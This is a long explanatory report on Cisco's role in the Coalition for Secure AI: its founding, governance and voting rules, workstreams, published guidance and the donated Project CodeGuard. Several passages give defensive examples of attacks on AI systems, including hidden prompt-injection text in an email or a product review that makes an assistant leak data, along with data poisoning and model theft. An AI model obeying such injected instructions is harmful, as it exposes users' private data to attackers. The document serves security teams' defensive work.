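# Cisco's role in the Coalition for Secure AI

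## What the coalition is and how Cisco came to found it with others

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, is an industry body that publishes free guidance and software for protecting AI systems from attack. Fourteen organisations launched it on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference on security policy. One of them was Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment and security products. Cisco engineer Omar Santos has co-chaired the coalition's governing board since the launch. In July 2026, Nvidia launched a newer body with a similar name, the Open Secure AI Alliance (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*).

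The founders complained that there was plenty of guidance but it did not fit together. The launch announcement from OASIS Open (2024), the standards organisation that hosts the coalition, described developers struggling with "a patchwork of guidelines and standards". CoSAI's charter has the same passage word for word, and Cisco's launch post, which Santos wrote, closely matches it. The three texts therefore give a single diagnosis that the founders agreed on beforehand.

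That diagnosis was fair and still holds. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained in 2026 that guidance was growing faster than anyone coordinated it, so a person who consults ten reputable bodies may find ten meanings of "AI risk". In May of that year CoSAI became a charter member of MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), which aims to give clear and consistent advice, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). CoSAI had set out two years earlier to make the field's guidance less fragmented, and it joined MOSAIC to align its own guides with those of other organizations.

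### The host and its rules

OASIS Open is a nonprofit consortium that develops open standards and open-source projects. It is based in Woburn, Massachusetts, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it oversaw several dozen software projects, many for cybersecurity tasks such as automating breach response. OASIS Open provides CoSAI with administration, public archives and a rulebook.

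OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) define an "open project" as a programme for developing code, specifications and other material under open-source licences. One or more sponsors start a project by submitting a charter, provided that their combined dues pass a minimum set by the OASIS board and that at least one named person will contribute. A founding sponsor therefore has to commit itself and pay at the start, but it need not have had the idea for the project or recruited the other sponsors.

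Taking part in the technical work is free. Anybody can read and download the material, and anybody with an account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, can comment or report an error. People who want to change a text or a program first sign a contributor licence agreement, which settles the project's right to use their contributions. An editor, whom OASIS calls a maintainer, then accepts or rejects the change. In its handbook for such projects, OASIS Open promises permanent free public access to everything a project delivers. Official discussions must take place on public tools, and no one may delete a contribution from the record, even a superseded one, which helps anyone trying to trace what a single company did.

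The charter requires the coalition to release documents and data under CC-BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even for profit, as long as they give credit. Code and models must be released under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and resell them and includes a patent licence from the contributors. A competitor of Cisco's can therefore build a product on material that Cisco's engineers wrote for the coalition without paying Cisco, as long as it includes the notices the licences require.

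### The founders and their tiers

Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal founded the coalition as Premier Sponsors, the higher of two tiers. Cisco was a founding member at the lower tier, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz.

Premier and ordinary sponsorship differ less than their titles suggest, so Cisco's tier is a poor guide to its influence. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists Premier sponsorship at $70,000 a year and ordinary sponsorship at $31,500 for organisations with 2,000 or more employees, as Cisco has. Sponsors in both tiers get one seat and one vote each on the governing board. According to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*, Premier sponsors also get more prominent publicity and can direct up to $20,000 of their dues to a service of their choice, if the board agrees. CoSAI's *TSC WS GOVERNANCE* document lets founding sponsors, like Premier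 sponsors, name a member of the technical steering committee.

The best evidence suggests that Google brought the fourteen together. Adkins and Venables (2024), then both senior security executives at Google, wrote on launch day in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that "we've been working to pull this coalition together over the past year". The "we" could include the industry peers mentioned in the previous sentence, but it more naturally refers to Google. A year later, in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025), Heather Adkins described Google more modestly as "a co-founder".

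The charter fits this account. Its example of existing work that a member might donate is the Secure AI Framework, a set of security practices that Google published in 2023. The first workstream, on the supply chain, took up work that Adkins and Venables described as already under way at Google.

Santos made no comparable claim for Cisco. Still, Cisco was probably more than a late signatory, because OASIS Open introduced Santos as co-chair in the launch release, and a board normally chooses its chairs before its public launch. How much of the preceding year's work Cisco did is unknown.

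In the release, Santos described joining as a sign of Cisco's commitment to AI security, and gave as its goals standard practices and technology that is "secure-by-design", meaning that protection is built in from the start. Speaking as co-chair, Santos also wanted to "eliminate redundancy" through partnerships. Santos was somewhat more specific in the blog post, arguing that practitioners should be able to use current controls "without needing to become experts in every facet of AI security", and that companies need common security standards for AI as they do for the rest of the digital world.

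Little in this sets Cisco apart from the other sponsors. IBM and Intel supplied very similar sentences for the same release, and Cisco did not promise particular staff or software in either text. Cisco also sells security products, and CoSAI advertises sponsorship partly as a way to "attract prospects". Santos did not mention this commercial benefit, nor did most of the other sponsors, and any estimate of how much it influenced Cisco would be a guess.

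### What the charter covers

The charter limits the coalition to security risks that are specific to AI systems, across building, integrating, deploying and operating them. Four of its examples come up again and again in the coalition's work:

- **Model theft.** An intruder copies the file of numerical weights that a company spent millions to train, and runs the model privately.
- **Data poisoning.** Someone plants doctored samples in the training data of a malware detector, which then learns to pass one family of malicious files as harmless.
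- **Prompt injection.** An email contains hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant obeys it as though its user had asked.
- **Extraction of private data.** An attacker questions a chatbot until it reproduces a customer's telephone number from its training data.

The charter also lists subtler attacks on privacy. In membership inference, for instance, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which may be enough to harm that person if the data came from a cancer clinic.

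The coalition's charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods), bias, hateful or abusive content, the generation of malware or phishing messages, and anything else that belongs to "content safety". Roughly, the coalition deals with attacks on an AI system, not with objectionable output from a system that works as built. For example, the charter covers a criminal who hides instructions in a web page so that somebody else's AI assistant installs a virus, but not one who asks a chatbot to write the virus. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the charter also lists "scaled abuse prevention" as in scope without defining it.

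Under the OASIS rules, a governing board may amend a project's binding scope only to clarify or narrow it, and even that takes a special majority. The coalition's board therefore could not vote to add an excluded topic such as bias. The scope limits formal specifications, however, so a discussion paper on an excluded topic would not break the same rule.

Neither Cisco nor any other participant does alignment research through CoSAI, meaning research on how to make an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. The charter does not mention the subject, either as included or as excluded. Its examples concern people who steal, corrupt or trick a model, not the model's own aims. Some security measures serve both purposes, since limits on what an AI system may access and records of what it did are useful whether an attacker or the system's own training caused it to misbehave.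 CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* page also lists "responsible scaling policies" among the proposed outputs on governance. AI developers use that phrase for commitments to tighten safeguards as models become more capable.

### The workstreams and the membership

CoSAI divides its technical work into workstreams, standing groups that each write guidance on one area. It began with three:

- **Software supply chain security** concerns provenance, a checkable record of where a model or dataset came from and who changed it, so that a buyer can tell whether anyone has tampered with a model since its training.
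- **Preparing defenders** is about what security teams should spend money and effort on as AI changes the attacks they face and the systems they protect.
- **AI security risk governance** aims at a common list of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard by which an organisation can judge its own readiness.

The charter called the third of these groups "AI Security and Privacy Governance", but its title and description no longer include the word "privacy".

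The coalition added a fourth workstream in June 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025). It develops secure designs for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running software or sending messages with limited human help. The founders had not created a separate workstream for agents in 2024. At the coalition's second anniversary, CoSAI (2026) listed agent security first among the year's achievements. It also listed several special interest groups, which are smaller teams that take on one question within a workstream.

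Membership grew fast and then levelled off. The coalition grew from the original fourteen organisations to more than 30 partners within about two months, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024), dated 19 September. OASIS Open counted 45 in June 2025 and "more than 45" that July. In February, its *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) gave the figure as "more than 40", although it also described the community as rapidly expanding. In late November 2026, CoSAI's *Leadership Team* page showed 44 organisations on the governing board. This is not quite a count of members, since a sponsor may leave its seat empty, but it suggests that the coalition has stayed about the same size for a year and a half while members came and went. The list includes Huawei, Lenovo and several universities, but no longer includes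 Chainguard and Wiz, two of the founders.

The coalition's top tier, its Premier Sponsors, has also changed. In November 2026 it consisted of EY, Google, Humana, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and Trend Micro. Five of the six founding Premier Sponsors remain, and the sixth, Intel, had moved down to the ordinary tier by July 2025. Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk and Zscaler joined as Premier Sponsors after the launch but are no longer on the Premier list. Cisco was listed in the ordinary tier in September 2024, July 2025 and November 2026.

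The charter named the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance among the groups the coalition hoped to work with, and by July 2026 both had joined its technical steering committee, along with OWASP, a nonprofit known for its guides to software security. The charter also called for a survey of the field from each of the three original workstreams by the end of 2024, but the first such paper that OASIS Open announced came in June 2025 and covered only the supply chain. The launch documents establish Cisco's status as a founding sponsor, its tier, and its stated aims, but they date from before the workstreams had produced anything, so only later records could show Cisco's share of the work.

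## What Cisco's posts in the coalition allow it to decide

Two Cisco employees hold leadership posts in the coalition. Omar Santos co-chairs the governing board, which sets strategy and approves official publications. Vinay Bansal co-leads the workstream for defenders with Josiah Hagen of the security company Trend Micro. As a founding sponsor, Cisco may also name a member of the technical steering committee, a group of experts that votes on each workstream's finished papers. Cisco cannot use any of these posts to publish or veto a paper by itself. Bansal has more control than Santos over what a draft says, although Santos has the more senior title.

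### Santos and the governing board

Santos has worked at Cisco for more than 25 years and directs its research on AI security and software vulnerabilities, according to Duke University's *Omar Santos*. Santos also had a long record at OASIS Open, the coalition's host, and has chaired the group there that maintains the Common Security Advisory Framework. The framework is a standard format for the notices in which vendors tell customers about product flaws. Software can read the format, so a customer can automatically check thousands of notices against its own equipment. OASIS Open announced that version 2.0 had been recognized as an international ISO/IEC standard. Santos also founded and co-chairs OpenEoX, which is working on a similar format for the dates when vendors stop supporting their products. OASIS Open (2025) published that group's first white paper in April 2025.

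Both projects, though not mainly about AI, show that Santos has experience getting competing vendors to agree on a common text, which is much of what a chair of CoSAI's board has to do.

Santos was also a director of OASIS Open when CoSAI launched, having won a two-year term in June 2023 (OASIS Open, 2023). So were Jay White of Microsoft and Daniel Riedel of GenLab, whose companies were also founding sponsors. Their seats on the board probably made it easier to choose OASIS as the host, but the three could not approve the project themselves, since an OASIS administrator approves new charters. Santos left the OASIS board in 2025, though CoSAI's website still describes Santos as a director. *Announcing the Results of the 2025 OASIS Board Elections* (OASIS Open, 2025) lists Jason Clinton and Sarah Liang, who represent Anthropic and EY on CoSAI's board, among that year's winners.

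Cisco has one vote on CoSAI's 44-organisation board, about 2% of the total. The board normally decides by consensus, but some decisions need a set majority. A "full majority" is more than half of all voting members, whether or not they take part, which would be 23 votes if all 44 organisations could vote. Approving a formal specification takes a "special majority", which OASIS Open defines as at least two thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. With 44 voting members, that would require 30 votes in favour, and 12 votes against would defeat the proposal. Cisco would therefore need 11 allies to vote down a specification.

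The project rules of OASIS Open do not give chairs a casting vote or a veto, so being chair does not add to Cisco's vote. The board picks one or two chairs from its own members by a full majority and can remove them the same way at any time. The chairs call the board's meetings, run its decision-making, deal with OASIS staff and manage communications with contributors and the public. They can also keep an electronic ballot open longer than the minimum of seven days.

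Still, whoever calls the meetings has some influence over what the board discusses and when. Neither the OASIS rules nor CoSAI's governance document requires a chair to step aside when the board considers something from the chair's employer, such as the software Cisco donated in February 2026.

It is much harder to tell how much Santos has used the post to influence decisions. The title doesn't show whether a chair spends weeks persuading reluctant members to accept a draft or just reads out the agenda. Press releases are little help. In one, OASIS Open (2026) quoted Santos welcoming Meta as a sponsor, which any chair would have done. The rules require a public note of each meeting's outcomes, but the note need not record who persuaded whom.

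### Who chairs the board now

Santos is probably now the board's only chair. Santos at first shared the role with David LaBianca of Google, and CoSAI listed both as co-chairs in September 2024. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) still gave LaBianca the title in February 2026. CoSAI's GitHub page still named both co-chairs in July 2026, but by 11 July its leadership page showed Amanda Walker as Google's board member, and in November that page marked only Santos as co-chair.

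The leadership page is more likely to be right about this, despite its outdated biography of Santos. A chair has to be a board member, and Walker now holds Google's only sponsor's seat. LaBianca could have stayed on the board only in some other kind of seat, and the page does not list one. The board did not have to choose a successor, because the rules allow a single chair.

The change at Google also shows that a company has little control over a chair's post. A sponsor can transfer its seat and vote to another employee by written notice, but it cannot transfer the chair because the board chooses who holds it. If Santos left Cisco, the company would keep its vote but lose the chair unless the board elected another Cisco employee.

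### Bansal's workstream and the technical committee

OASIS Open named Bansal and Hagen as leads of the defenders workstream in July 2025, and CoSAI still listed them in April 2026. Under CoSAI's governance document (CoSAI, 2024), the technical steering committee appoints leads when a workstream starts and reconfirms them every year. It does so by "lazy consensus", meaning a proposal passes unless somebody objects. A lead does not have to work for a sponsor.

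The leads set the agenda for meetings, keep the minutes and make sure the work follows the committee's roadmap. They should also serve as the workstream's maintainers. If a contributor proposes a new paragraph on how to log an AI agent's actions, for example, Bansal can help decide whether it goes into the draft, a power Santos does not have as chair of the board.

Bansal's power also has limits. Hagen has the same powers. People proposing a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments, and any contribution the two leads reject stays on the public record. The board can remove a maintainer who fails to do the job.

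Cisco's right to a seat on the technical committee is the main lasting benefit of having been a founder. Lenovo and Huawei, which joined later as ordinary sponsors, have a vote on the board but no right to a committee seat, and would have to pay for the Premier tier to get one. Cisco could lose its right, since the board reviews the rules on committee seats every year.

A seat on this committee carries a larger share of the vote than a seat on the board. According to the November 2026 list, the nine Premier Sponsors and seven founders in the ordinary tier were entitled to seats, 16 in all. The rules allow at most four more seats for organisations that are not sponsors, one per workstream. Cisco would have one vote in 20 if every seat were filled, compared with one in 44 on the board. No company may have more than one voting seat, and a member who misses two meetings in a row without notice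 or a stand-in loses the vote until they have attended two more. Neither CoSAI's leadership page nor the announcement of the committee's formation names a representative from Cisco, so it is unclear whether Cisco uses its seat.

### How a paper becomes official

In July 2026, CoSAI (2026) listed a guide to "zero trust" for AI systems as coming soon from Bansal's workstream. Zero trust is an approach to security in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network. Under the current procedure, such a guide has to pass through four steps:

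1. **Agreement in the workstream.** Bansal and Hagen secure the agreement of the contributors, and the two leads must themselves agree that the text is ready.
2. **Review.** The leads ask the technical committee and the governing board to review the text at the same time, for five days. Santos can comment at this point, as can Cisco's committee member if there is one.
3. **Committee vote.** A full majority of the committee must approve the guide. Cisco has at most one vote.
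4. **Board approval.** The board holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days, and can move to a formal vote. Cisco again has one vote.

The OASIS rules require that contributors get at least 14 days' notice before the board starts to decide on an official release. Even a guide that nobody opposes therefore takes at least 17 days from that notice to approval.

Cisco's people can delay a paper more easily than they can get one approved. If Bansal thinks the guide isn't ready, it doesn't go forward unless the committee steps in or chooses another lead. Even with Bansal's approval, the guide needs the agreement of Hagen, most of the committee and the board. Cisco also has little formal say over the first step in the other three workstreams, where Bansal is not a lead and Cisco's engineers can contribute like anyone else.

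### How Cisco compares with Google, IBM and Anthropic

IBM and Anthropic have held the posts with the widest technical reach. The Technical Steering Committee elected J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs in October 2024, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024). The committee oversees every workstream. Bansal leads only one, and Santos's board sees papers mainly once they are finished. Rao also represents IBM on the board. Committee chairs must be re-elected or reconfirmed every two years, and Rao and Srinivasan were still in place in July 2026.

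Anthropic is an ordinary sponsor like Cisco, so the lower tier has not kept companies out of the top posts. Small size has not kept them out either. Adversa AI, a start-up, described itself in July 2025 as a co-lead of the workstream on AI agents.

Google has probably lost the most formal authority, if LaBianca has stepped down. It still has a vote on the board and the right to a committee seat, along with other ways to shape the coalition's work. In September 2025, OASIS Open announced that Google had donated its AI security framework to CoSAI, and Rao expected the donation to speed up several workstreams. A company can greatly influence what the coalition publishes by supplying the first draft, regardless of which posts its employees hold.

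Cisco belongs to a small group of companies with senior posts, and it has held a board chair position for longer than any other company. But IBM and Anthropic have been better placed to steer the technical work as a whole.

### Whether vendors control the guidance

One objection is that companies which sell AI and security products are paying to govern the advice their customers will read. For example, the charter (CoSAI, 2024) gives the defenders workstream the task of identifying "needed investments" in defence, and both of the workstream's leads work for companies that sell defensive products. Even in good faith, people who spend their careers building a certain kind of product may overrate it and give less thought to cheaper measures, such as not connecting an AI system to sensitive data.

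CoSAI has several safeguards against papers that steer readers towards Cisco's products. Anybody can comment on the public drafts, join a workstream's mailing list and attend its meetings. The coalition bans sales pitches at its meetings. The sponsors compete with one another, so Microsoft or Google would have good reason to object to a paper that favoured Cisco. Some board members, like the health insurer Humana, mostly buy security products, and others, like the Technical University of Munich, mostly study them.

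These safeguards work well against favouritism towards one company, but less well against a bias that most vendors share, such as a preference for advice to buy more tools, because rivals have no reason to object. Outside critics can object publicly, but the sponsors still decide whether the paper becomes official.

The seats for non-sponsors are a better answer because they come with votes. Van der Veer reported in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (2025) that the board agreed unanimously in March 2025 to offer one to OWASP, the software security nonprofit, which would be the first non-sponsor on the committee. By then the committee had existed for five months with only sponsors on it. The AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance followed. The committee must also choose its voting representative on the governing board from the non-sponsors, so that no company gets a second vote there.

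But the board appoints the non-sponsors, and they are not all fully independent of it, because IBM and Meta, both Premier Sponsors, launched the AI Alliance in 2023. Non-sponsors can hold at most four of the committee's 20 possible seats, and the committee's representative has one vote on a board of more than 40 sponsors. The objection is therefore largely right about sponsors as a group, who make the final decision on what CoSAI publishes. It is much weaker against Cisco alone, because the other sponsors can outvote Cisco at every stage after the workstream's draft.

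## What the workstreams have published and Cisco's share in it

The clearest evidence of Cisco's work on CoSAI's papers comes from the defenders workstream, which Vinay Bansal co-leads. That workstream's three main papers from July 2025 to May 2026 credit five Cisco employees, including Bansal. The supply chain workstream's paper on signing AI models credits nobody from Cisco.

CoSAI missed its charter's end-of-2024 deadline for the first surveys of the field. The governing board approved the supply chain survey on 12 June 2025 and the defenders' survey on 14 July, so both were about half a year late. The risk governance workstream may never have produced a survey. CoSAI did not announce one at its first anniversary in July 2025 or include one in its list of the following year's publications.

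The coalition has kept its more recent promises. In its second-anniversary review, CoSAI (2026) said three more documents were coming soon, and all three appeared within eleven weeks. It announced the guide to zero trust for AI systems on 16 September, a second version of its guidance on connecting agents to tools on 25 September, and a maturity model for the AI supply chain on 5 October.

### Supply chain: how signing exposes tampering

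AI models often pass through several organisations before they reach a user. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this by taking an existing model and training it further on poisoned data. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which the board approved on 29 September 2025, sets out a way for users to check that they have the model its producer released:

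1. **The producer takes fingerprints.** A model usually consists of several files. The producer runs each one through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. If anyone changes even one number in the file, the function gives a different string.
2. **The producer signs the list.** The producer puts all the fingerprints in one list, called a manifest, and signs it with a secret digital key. The signature ties the list to the producer's identity.
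3. **The user checks the signature.** The user decides whether to trust that producer, then confirms that the signature is genuine.
4. **The user compares fingerprints.** The user's software computes fresh fingerprints from the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list. If any of them differs, the check fails.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a download site and replaces a model's weights. The new file no longer matches its fingerprint in the producer's signed list. The intruder could change the list too, but could not sign it as the producer without the producer's key. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and again just before the software loads the model, since someone could alter the files in between.

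A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones the producer signed. It is still valid if the producer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, and it doesn't show that the model is accurate, fair or hard to trick. Producers can add signed statements about training data or test scores, but those signatures show only who made the statements, not whether they are true. CoSAI says users should stop trusting a producer who turns out to have made a false claim. That works only if someone discovers the false claim, and CoSAI points out that users often can't inspect a model's training data.

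Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which shows that signing is practical on a large scale. NVIDIA's signing isn't evidence of CoSAI's influence, because it began six months before the paper came out and uses a format from OpenSSF, a separate body that works on the security of open-source software. OpenSSF has said it is working with CoSAI to add details to the format, such as the sources of training data.

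### Defenders: the workstream Cisco co-leads

CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) starts from the complaint that security teams have plenty of frameworks but struggle to put them into practice. It divides the risks that AI brings to an organisation into three kinds:

- **Attacks on AI systems**, such as prompt injection, data extraction and poisoning.
- **Attacks that use AI**, in which criminals carry out familiar attacks faster and on a larger scale.
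- **Bad decisions in business processes.** If an attacker compromises a model that approves expenses, for example, the company may pay many false claims before anyone notices.

Under its charter, the workstream was supposed to concentrate on attacks that use AI, especially the hacking abilities of present and future models, but the paper is mostly about protecting AI systems themselves. It offers little to a security team worried about AI-assisted hackers beyond the suggestion to use AI for defence too.

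CoSAI considers each of the best-known frameworks useful but incomplete. It calls the guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, the strongest foundation for managing AI risk systematically, but says organisations that follow it often know their risks without knowing how to reduce them. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the nonprofit MITRE, covers more than 80 techniques but lacks matching defences. CoSAI praises OWASP's top-ten list of risks for language models because teams can act on it immediately. However, the list leaves out other kinds of AI and fits poorly with company-wide risk management.

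These criticisms are plausible, but CoSAI supports them with its contributors' judgement rather than data on organisations that tried the frameworks. It also called for "framework convergence, not proliferation" and then published several frameworks of its own, though it based the next one on NIST's existing procedure.

The practical advice covers six areas:

- **Threats and vendors.** Find out where a model came from and what data its developers used to adapt it, and ask vendors how they respond when it produces harmful output.
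- **Incident response.** Log prompts and answers, and write procedures for AI failures. A team can't stop an attack by blocking an internet address if the attack is an ordinary sentence typed into a chatbot.
- **Supply chain.** Extend existing software controls to models and agent tools.
- **Governance.** Decide in advance who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision.
- **Access.** Give AI agents their own identities and only the access their work requires.
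- **AI for defence.** Begin with low-risk tasks in which human analysts check the results.

Any vendor bias of the kind discussed earlier is slight in this paper. CoSAI states without evidence that "Enterprises urgently need AI security products", which fits the suspicion of bias. But most of the advice calls for staff time rather than purchases, and the paper does not mention any Cisco product. It also warns that every AI tool a company deploys for defence gives attackers another target.

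### An incident worked through

One of the main criticisms in the paper was that ordinary response plans fail when an attacker compromises an AI system. The workstream tried to fix this with CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, dated 27 October 2025, which adapts NIST's procedure for handling security incidents to chatbots, agents and systems that look up documents before answering.

Imagine a shop whose chatbot can look up orders and reads product reviews to answer questions. An attacker posts a review containing hidden instructions, and the chatbot starts giving customers other people's addresses. A team that followed the framework would respond roughly as follows:

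1. **Detect.** The shop already logs every prompt, answer, retrieved document and database request. A filter finds personal data in the chatbot's answers and raises an alarm. An analyst confirms the leak and estimates how many customers it affects.
2. **Contain.** The team first copies the logs and settings, because emergency changes could destroy evidence. It then disconnects the chatbot from the order database and removes the reviews from its sources. The incident commander decides whether to take the model offline, after consulting the lawyers.
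3. **Investigate.** The team traces the leaked addresses back through each session to the review that the chatbot had just read. It works from saved answers because the same prompt may produce a different answer next time.
4. **Recover.** The team deletes the review, tightens the chatbot's access to orders and repeats the attack to make sure that it now fails. It restores the service in stages with extra monitoring, and tells the affected customers and any regulators the law requires. Within one or two weeks, it meets to review what went wrong.

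CoSAI also supplies sample playbooks for software to run, based on an OASIS format called CACAO. The prompt injection playbook scans for "known adversarial templates", so an attack with new wording could get past it. It also uses a "decision" step, which is not among the eight step types CoSAI lists for the format in the same document. Software that follows the format strictly would probably reject the playbook, which suggests that nobody ran it in such software before publication. Teams can still use the written procedure, but they can't count on the sample running as published.

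The charter's examples concern human attackers, but the workstream has since paid more attention to AI systems that misbehave without an attacker. In 2025 its example of "rogue" AI was an assistant that closed a curtain when its user said thanks. When CoSAI announced the zero trust guide in September 2026, it described the AI system itself as the newest kind of insider threat. According to the announcement's title, "authorization can't live inside the model", meaning something outside the model has to enforce what the model may do.

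### Risk governance and agents

If the shop bought its chatbot from several suppliers, each could blame another for the leak. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on 26 May 2026, is meant to settle in advance who answers for what. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. In a case like the shop's, responsibility would fall as follows:

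- The **model provider** answers for the model's weakness to prompt injection and for documenting it.
- The **platform provider** answers for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits the damage.
- The **application developer** answers for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the addresses.
- The **shop** answers for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having a response plan.

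The framework requires an organisation to break each AI system into components, name exactly one accountable party for each component, and keep evidence such as test results and audit reports. CoSAI spreads this work over phases of 30 days, 90 days and 12 months. Organisations must also rate their agents from level 0, for systems that only give information, to level 5, for agents that make decisions across several areas, with people reviewing them only afterwards. At levels 4 and 5, organisations should test the off switch every month or after each deployment.

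CoSAI's framework makes one party accountable except for the most independent agents, at levels 4 and 5, where the agent platform's provider shares accountability with the application developer. Yet a clear owner matters most when an agent acts with little supervision. The framework also does not set penalties, so a company has to write those into its contracts.

It is somewhat unclear which workstream produced the framework. The cover names the defenders workstream, as does the launch post, CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). But contributors first discussed the idea in the risk governance workstream, as a proposal called *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, and CoSAI's July 2026 review lists the group responsible under that workstream. Both workstreams probably contributed, and Bansal co-leads only the defenders workstream.

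The CoSAI Risk Map belongs more clearly to risk governance, the workstream that also includes Cisco's Project CodeGuard. CoSAI describes the map as a framework for identifying, analysing and reducing security risks in AI systems. It defines eight roles, such as data provider, model provider and application developer, and the responsibility framework uses the same roles. An organisation can work out which roles it plays and therefore which risks it has to address. For instance, a bank that buys a finished chatbot can control what its staff type into the chatbot but cannot secure the model's training. In December 2025, CoSAI posted advice on putting the map into practice.

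CoSAI's work on agents began in July 2025, when its technical steering committee published a set of principles. According to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025), people should govern agents and remain accountable for them, agents should have strict limits, and their actions should be open to checking. In January 2026, the agents workstream published a paper on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The coalition's speakers at that year's RSAC security conference presented nearly forty threats to such connections, in twelve categories. In April, CoSAI published a paper on how agents prove their identity and obtain access. CoSAI's annual review does not credit Cisco or any other company with particular papers on agents.

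### Cisco's people in the credits

The credits of the four papers described in most detail above show where Cisco's staff took part and who else had a leading role.

| Paper | Named Cisco staff | Others with leading credits |
|---|---|---|
| *Signing ML Artifacts* | None | Five editors from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters |
| *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* | Vinay Bansal, workstream co-lead; Shrey Bagga, one of ten contributors | Two editors, from Anthropic and IBM |
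| *AI Incident Response Framework* | Bansal, workstream co-lead; Taha Mehdi and Siddhartha Rao, two of ten editors | Eight other editors, two of them from Trend Micro |
| *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* | Bansal, workstream co-lead and one of nine contributors; Nik Kale, one of nine reviewers | Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson, editors and equal authors |

Cisco's largest documented share is in the incident response framework, where it tied with Trend Micro for the most editors. Its part in the responsibility framework looks smaller, because none of the three equal authors is listed as Cisco staff. The launch post lists Cisco first among the contributing companies, but the order of names in a promotional post is weak evidence of who did the work.

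A similar post about signing, CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, mentions experts from Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The mention refers to the coalition as a whole, so it does not contradict the signing paper's credits. Credits do not show who wrote which passage or how long anyone worked on a paper, and Bansal appears on all three defenders papers partly because CoSAI lists the workstream's leads on each one.

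### Whether anyone has tested or used the guidance

Most of this guidance is expert consensus, except for the guidance on signing, where anyone can repeat the basic check. CoSAI does not report experiments showing that testing an agent's off switch monthly is better than testing it weekly, or that its response plan limits the damage from a leak. The advice is worth taking seriously because specialists from rival companies agree on it, though they may all share the same mistakes.

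Researchers could test CoSAI's framework fairly easily by giving two groups of security teams the same simulated chatbot leak, letting only one group use the framework, and comparing how quickly each group stopped the leak and how much evidence it kept. No independent evaluation of this kind appears to have been published.

There are some signs of outside use. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* from RockCyber, a security consultancy, builds on CoSAI's incident framework, and a training list called *Incident Response* puts the framework under "Start here". Both are evidence that practitioners outside the coalition find the framework worth recommending, but not that it has helped anyone during a real attack. An online tool called *CoSAI Wizards* applies a draft of the responsibility framework, but it appears to come from Stout, one of that framework's authors, so it is not independent evidence.

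The defenders workstream's GitHub repository had drawn modest interest by July 2026, with 63 stars (similar to bookmarks) and 36 forks (copies made by other users). Use of the papers could be considerably wider, because companies can read them without starring or forking the repository and seldom publish how they handled a breach.

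## Project CodeGuard and Cisco's other open-source security work

Project CodeGuard is a free set of security instructions for coding agents, and it appears to be the only software Cisco has given to CoSAI. In Cisco's own test, an agent that could consult the instructions wrote code with 36% fewer suspected flaws. Nobody outside Cisco appears to have published a test of CodeGuard. Cisco has taken its other open-source security projects elsewhere.

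Cisco first wrote CodeGuard for its own developers, whose coding agents were making mistakes such as leaving passwords in the code or using weak encryption. It released the project to the public on 16 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco unveils Project CodeGuard, an open-source framework to secure AI-written software* (2025). Cisco donated CodeGuard to CoSAI on 9 February 2026, and a special interest group in the risk governance workstream now develops it.

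Santos (2026), the board co-chair who announced the donation, gave neutrality as one reason for it. CodeGuard has to work with coding agents from competing companies, and those companies may be more willing to support rules that no single vendor controls.

### How the rules reach a coding agent

Before a coding agent writes anything, it reads the developer's request along with any standing instructions stored with the project. CodeGuard adds to the standing instructions. Its core set has 23 rules, according to Project CodeGuard's *Getting Started*, and each is a plain text file on one subject, such as file uploads or mobile apps. They reach the agent in three ways:

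- **Always-active rules** apply to every task. There are three, on passwords and keys, encryption algorithms, and digital certificates.
- **Skills** are packages of instructions that an agent opens when a task needs them. The CodeGuard skill has an index that matches rules to subjects and programming languages. For a database query written in SQL, for example, the index adds two rules to the three that always apply.
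- **Translators** are small programs that convert one master copy of a rule into the format each coding tool expects. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex all look for instructions in different folders.

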